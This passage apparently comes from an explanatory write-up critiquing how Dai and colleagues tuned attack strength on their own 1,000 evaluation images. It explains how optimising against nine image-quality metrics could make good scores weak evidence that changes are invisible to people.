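Dai and colleagues chose the strength of this adjustment separately for each attack, using the value that gave the best quality scores on the same 1,000 images they used for evaluation. This is a weak form of optimising against the metrics, because choosing one setting per attack leaves little room to exploit the metrics' errors. An attacker who adjusted every pixel to improve all nine scores could exploit those errors far more, and good scores on all nine would then be much weaker evidence that people can't see the change.
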